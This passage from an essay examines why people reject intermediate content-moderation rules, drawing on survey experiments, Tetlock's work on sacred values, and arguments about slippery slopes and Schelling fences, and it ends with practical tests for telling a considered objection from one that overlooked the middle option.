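Americans wanted the platform to act on 53% of the posts but wanted a further penalty for only 16%, so for at least 37% of posts they wanted only the platform to act. Among Germans, the figure was at least 34%. About 60% of participants thought "Women should be punched in the face" was very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it. People can probably tell the three questions apart, even if they confuse them in public debate.

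### Severity and probability in ordinary judgements

People's judgements vary with the severity of the speech. Munzert and colleagues found that support for some penalty from the platform was 55 percentage points higher for the most violent posts than for mildly discriminatory ones. Pradel and colleagues found that, compared with polite criticism, threats raised support for moderation by about 42 points and insults by about 19.

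Kozyreva and colleagues varied the consequences of the posts. In the severe version of the election case, for example, a violent demonstration followed the posts and five people died. Severe consequences made people 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post and 19 points more likely to suspend the account.

This looks like expected-value reasoning, and Kozyreva and colleagues say the results fit a view that judges actions by their outcomes. But participants learned what had happened after the posts, so the experiment varied the size of the harm but not its probability. Removing the posts also could not undo deaths that had already occurred. The larger effect on suspensions may mean that people were partly punishing the author, though they may also have wanted to stop him from making similar posts.

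The size of an author's audience is a better test. If a false post is dangerous, it should usually be more dangerous when a million people follow the author. Overall, though, the number of followers made little difference. Democrats were 3 points more likely to remove posts by accounts with over a million followers, while people who put free expression first were less likely to remove them. The second group could argue that a large audience also loses more when a post is removed.

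Researchers have studied probability much less. The political scientist George Marcus and colleagues reported in 1995 that telling people a disliked group was gaining support did not make them less willing to grant it civil liberties. In *Strangers in Your Town*, Merola suspected that the information had been too weak. Participants who read the more alarming version put the group's chance of gaining power at only 21%, while the other participants put it at 13%.

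She asked 268 students to name the group they liked least, which was most often the Ku Klux Klan. The students then read that the group was running candidates for mayor and city council in their home town, with either a high or a low chance of success. This time the group's chances affected how much freedom the students would allow it. However, the study varied the probability of winning power, not of causing violence. Winning votes is also a strange reason to restrict a group's speech, since persuading voters is one of the main things free speech is for.

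In *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech*, participants read a news story about a speech attacking American foreign policy. According to LSE (2017), some versions named the speaker as Jason Thompson and others as Abdullah Ibrahim, and some ended with an explicit call for violence. One headline said that the FBI had arrested him for advocating terrorism. The paper reports that the speaker's apparent ethnicity and officials' description of the speech often mattered about as much as the call for violence. People may well consider probability, then, but, more worryingly, estimate it partly from the speaker's name.

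### Loyalty to a side

People might also avoid intermediate positions because a qualified opinion can sound like support for the opponents. Suppose 100 people on a forum say that "there have to be some limits", and 70 of them want a broad ban while 30 want only to remove specific threats. A reader who assumes that anyone who says this wants a broad ban will be right 70% of the time. If 20 of the 30 moderates then keep quiet to avoid suspicion, the reader will be right 87.5% of the time, and the other 10 will have even more reason to keep quiet.

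The listener's guess about the speaker may be reasonable, but it is a bad reason to reject the policy, because the policy would work equally well whoever proposed it. Keeping quiet can also be sensible for each moderate, even though their silence makes the debate worse.

Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 3,357 Americans whether they would remove posts attacking black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people. Democrats removed more, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. But members of both parties removed more posts as the language became more severe, and neither party was more likely to remove a post because an opponent wrote it.

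The participants then guessed how typical members of each party would decide. Democrats underestimated how many posts attacking black people Republicans would remove, and overestimated how many posts attacking white people they would remove. Republicans badly underestimated how many antisemitic posts Democrats would remove. Solomon and colleagues suggest that people who exaggerate such disagreements may avoid talking to the other party for fear of an angry reaction. They did not test whether anyone had kept a moderate opinion quiet, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

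People seem to favour their own side less when they judge particular posts. Kozyreva and colleagues found little sign of such favouritism. Munzert and colleagues found that Americans were more tolerant of hateful posts by people who shared their ideology, but the German results were not statistically significant.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people object to the comparison itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues describe a sacred value, also called a protected value, as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" (quoted in Bet On It's *Tetlock the Prophet*). Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* gives the example of asking parents how much money their children are worth, a question most would find offensive as well as difficult.

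*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant that would save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.

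Choosing between free speech and human life is more like choosing which of two boys to save than weighing one boy's life against money, since many people hold both values sacred. But an official who weighs them carefully will also mention enforcement costs and a break-even probability of 0.64%, which may sound like putting a price on a life.

Intermediate positions are especially vulnerable to this reaction. The managers of a platform that removes only posts naming a target must admit that they have silenced some people and knowingly accepted the harm the remaining posts will do. Supporters of a total ban and supporters of full permission also accept trade-offs, but they can avoid mentioning them by saying that no life is worth risking or that free speech must never be compromised.

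Refusing to consider trade-offs is mostly a mistake as a reason for choosing a policy, because refusing to discuss a loss does not prevent it. The refusal can still be useful, since an official who will not even consider jailing critics is harder to frighten into it during a panic. The experiments were about subjects other than censorship, so we can only guess how strongly people would react to a calculation about speech.

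### Slippery slopes

People who see an intermediate position may still reject it because they expect it to lead to something worse. Schauer's 1985 article *Slippery Slopes* sets out the structure of this argument. Someone making it accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the proposed restriction is harmless in itself, but fears it will make a dangerous one more likely. In the Skokie case, for instance, someone might not mind a town silencing a few Nazis but fear that other towns would then silence civil rights marchers.

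Schauer distinguished the slippery slope argument from the complaint that a rule is already too broad, which is an objection to the rule itself. He also pointed out that the other side can nearly always describe a slope in the opposite direction. If banning threats might lead to banning criticism, permitting threats might lead to permitting voter intimidation. Whether either happens depends on the people and institutions involved. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that the first step only has to make the next one more likely, not inevitable.

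*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Eugene Volokh, 2003) describes several ways this can happen. People may assume that the reasons for an existing law are probably sound, and then accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. Judges may extend a vague exception in steps too small to provoke much resistance. Or a law may be so easy to evade that people demand a stricter one.

The last of these can produce a result that most people oppose. Suppose the town's voters have the following preferences about the newsletter.

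| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | No restriction | Full ban | Rule against naming targets |
| 35% | Full ban | Rule against naming targets | No restriction |
| 30% | Rule against naming targets | No restriction | Full ban |

The voters in the first row dislike restrictions, but they think a law that everyone openly evades is worst of all, because it teaches people to ignore the law.

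In a vote between no restriction and the rule against naming targets, the rule wins 65% to 35%. The editors then evade it by describing their targets without naming them. In a second vote, the full ban beats the rule 70% to 30%. The town now has a ban, although 65% of its voters would rather have no restriction. Those voters could repeal it, so the slope also requires something that makes repeal difficult, such as a council that rarely reopens old questions.

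The 30% who like the narrow rule best could have prevented this by voting against it. If they foresee the second vote, they have good reason to reject their favourite policy.

The strength of this reason depends on how likely a limited restriction is to slip into a full ban. In the invented figures for the forum, removing specific calls for violence gained 4 units compared with allowing everything, and a full ban lost 2. If removal has a probability q of turning into a full ban, its expected value is 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q, which is better than allowing everything as long as q is below about 67%. If allowing everything also has a 20% chance of leading to a full ban, its expected value is −0.4, and removal is better as long as q is below about 73%.

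People who warn of slippery slopes rarely estimate q, and neither do people who dismiss the warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes how a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, defended a 1993 rule meant to keep minors away from cigarette machines by saying there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Such assurances can fail, but Americans were turning against smoking anyway, so the first rule may have had little to do with the second.

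### Lines that are easy to defend

A simple line can also help people cooperate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such an answer is called a focal point. People choose it because each expects the other to think of it, even if it is not otherwise the best choice.

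A rule of "no exceptions" can help people who want to protect free speech because they can all see when somebody makes an exception, even if they disagree about which exceptions would be harmless. If the rule instead bans only speech that does more harm than good, each of them will draw the line somewhere different, and a government can move it without anyone being sure that it has.

Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* begins with an alien who asks why people who dislike Holocaust denial don't just ban it and leave other unpopular opinions alone. One answer is that people's values may change with each step they take. Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might be willing to take five, but those five would change him slightly, and he might then be willing to take five more. He would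 do better to choose a limit beforehand and ask a friend to destroy his most valuable possessions if he exceeds it.

Another answer is that small groups need allies. If each unpopular group defends only its own speech, a government can silence them one at a time. They are safer if they all agree to resist the first restriction, even when it applies to people they despise.

These are good reasons to reject a vague intermediate position, but weaker reasons to reject a precise one. Gandhi's best limit was five pills rather than zero. A rule against publishing a target's home address is also easy to recognise, so people could agree to defend that line too. Americans have not been defending a line of "no exceptions", because their law already has exceptions for threats and fraud, and these have not led to a general power to suppress opinions.

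### Telling a rejected option from an overlooked one

Someone who favours an extreme may have considered intermediate positions and found them worse. An intermediate rule may, for example, be too vague to apply consistently. Munzert and colleagues found that people disagreed a lot about what to do with posts that were not among the most extreme, and moderators may disagree too. If so, their errors could do more harm than the rule prevents.

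A rule can also take too much work to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that the U.S. Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception, partly because the justices found the test so hard to administer.

Asking someone what is wrong with a specific option can show whether they have overlooked it or rejected it. The option has to be specific enough for a moderator to apply, such as "remove posts that give the home address of a person the author wants attacked". A person who answers that censorship is dangerous, or that violence is terrible, has probably only considered the opposite extreme. But if they say that moderators would also remove warnings to the victims, or that attackers would switch to private messages, they have considered the option and given a reason that others can check.

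One can then ask what would change an opponent's mind. Someone worried about wrongful removals might accept the rule if a trial showed that moderators made few of them. Someone worried about a slippery slope might accept it if it expired after a year unless the members voted to renew it. Someone who would still refuse may object on principle, as Justice Black did in *Dennis* when he granted that speech could be dangerous but opposed the restriction anyway.

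The last check is whether the objection would also rule out exceptions the person already accepts. Someone who says that any restriction will end in general censorship, but supports the law against death threats, needs to explain why the address rule would be more likely to spread. Similarly, someone who wants to ban all talk of political violence because any of it might inspire an attack, but would leave histories of the French Revolution in the library, needs to explain why those histories are different.
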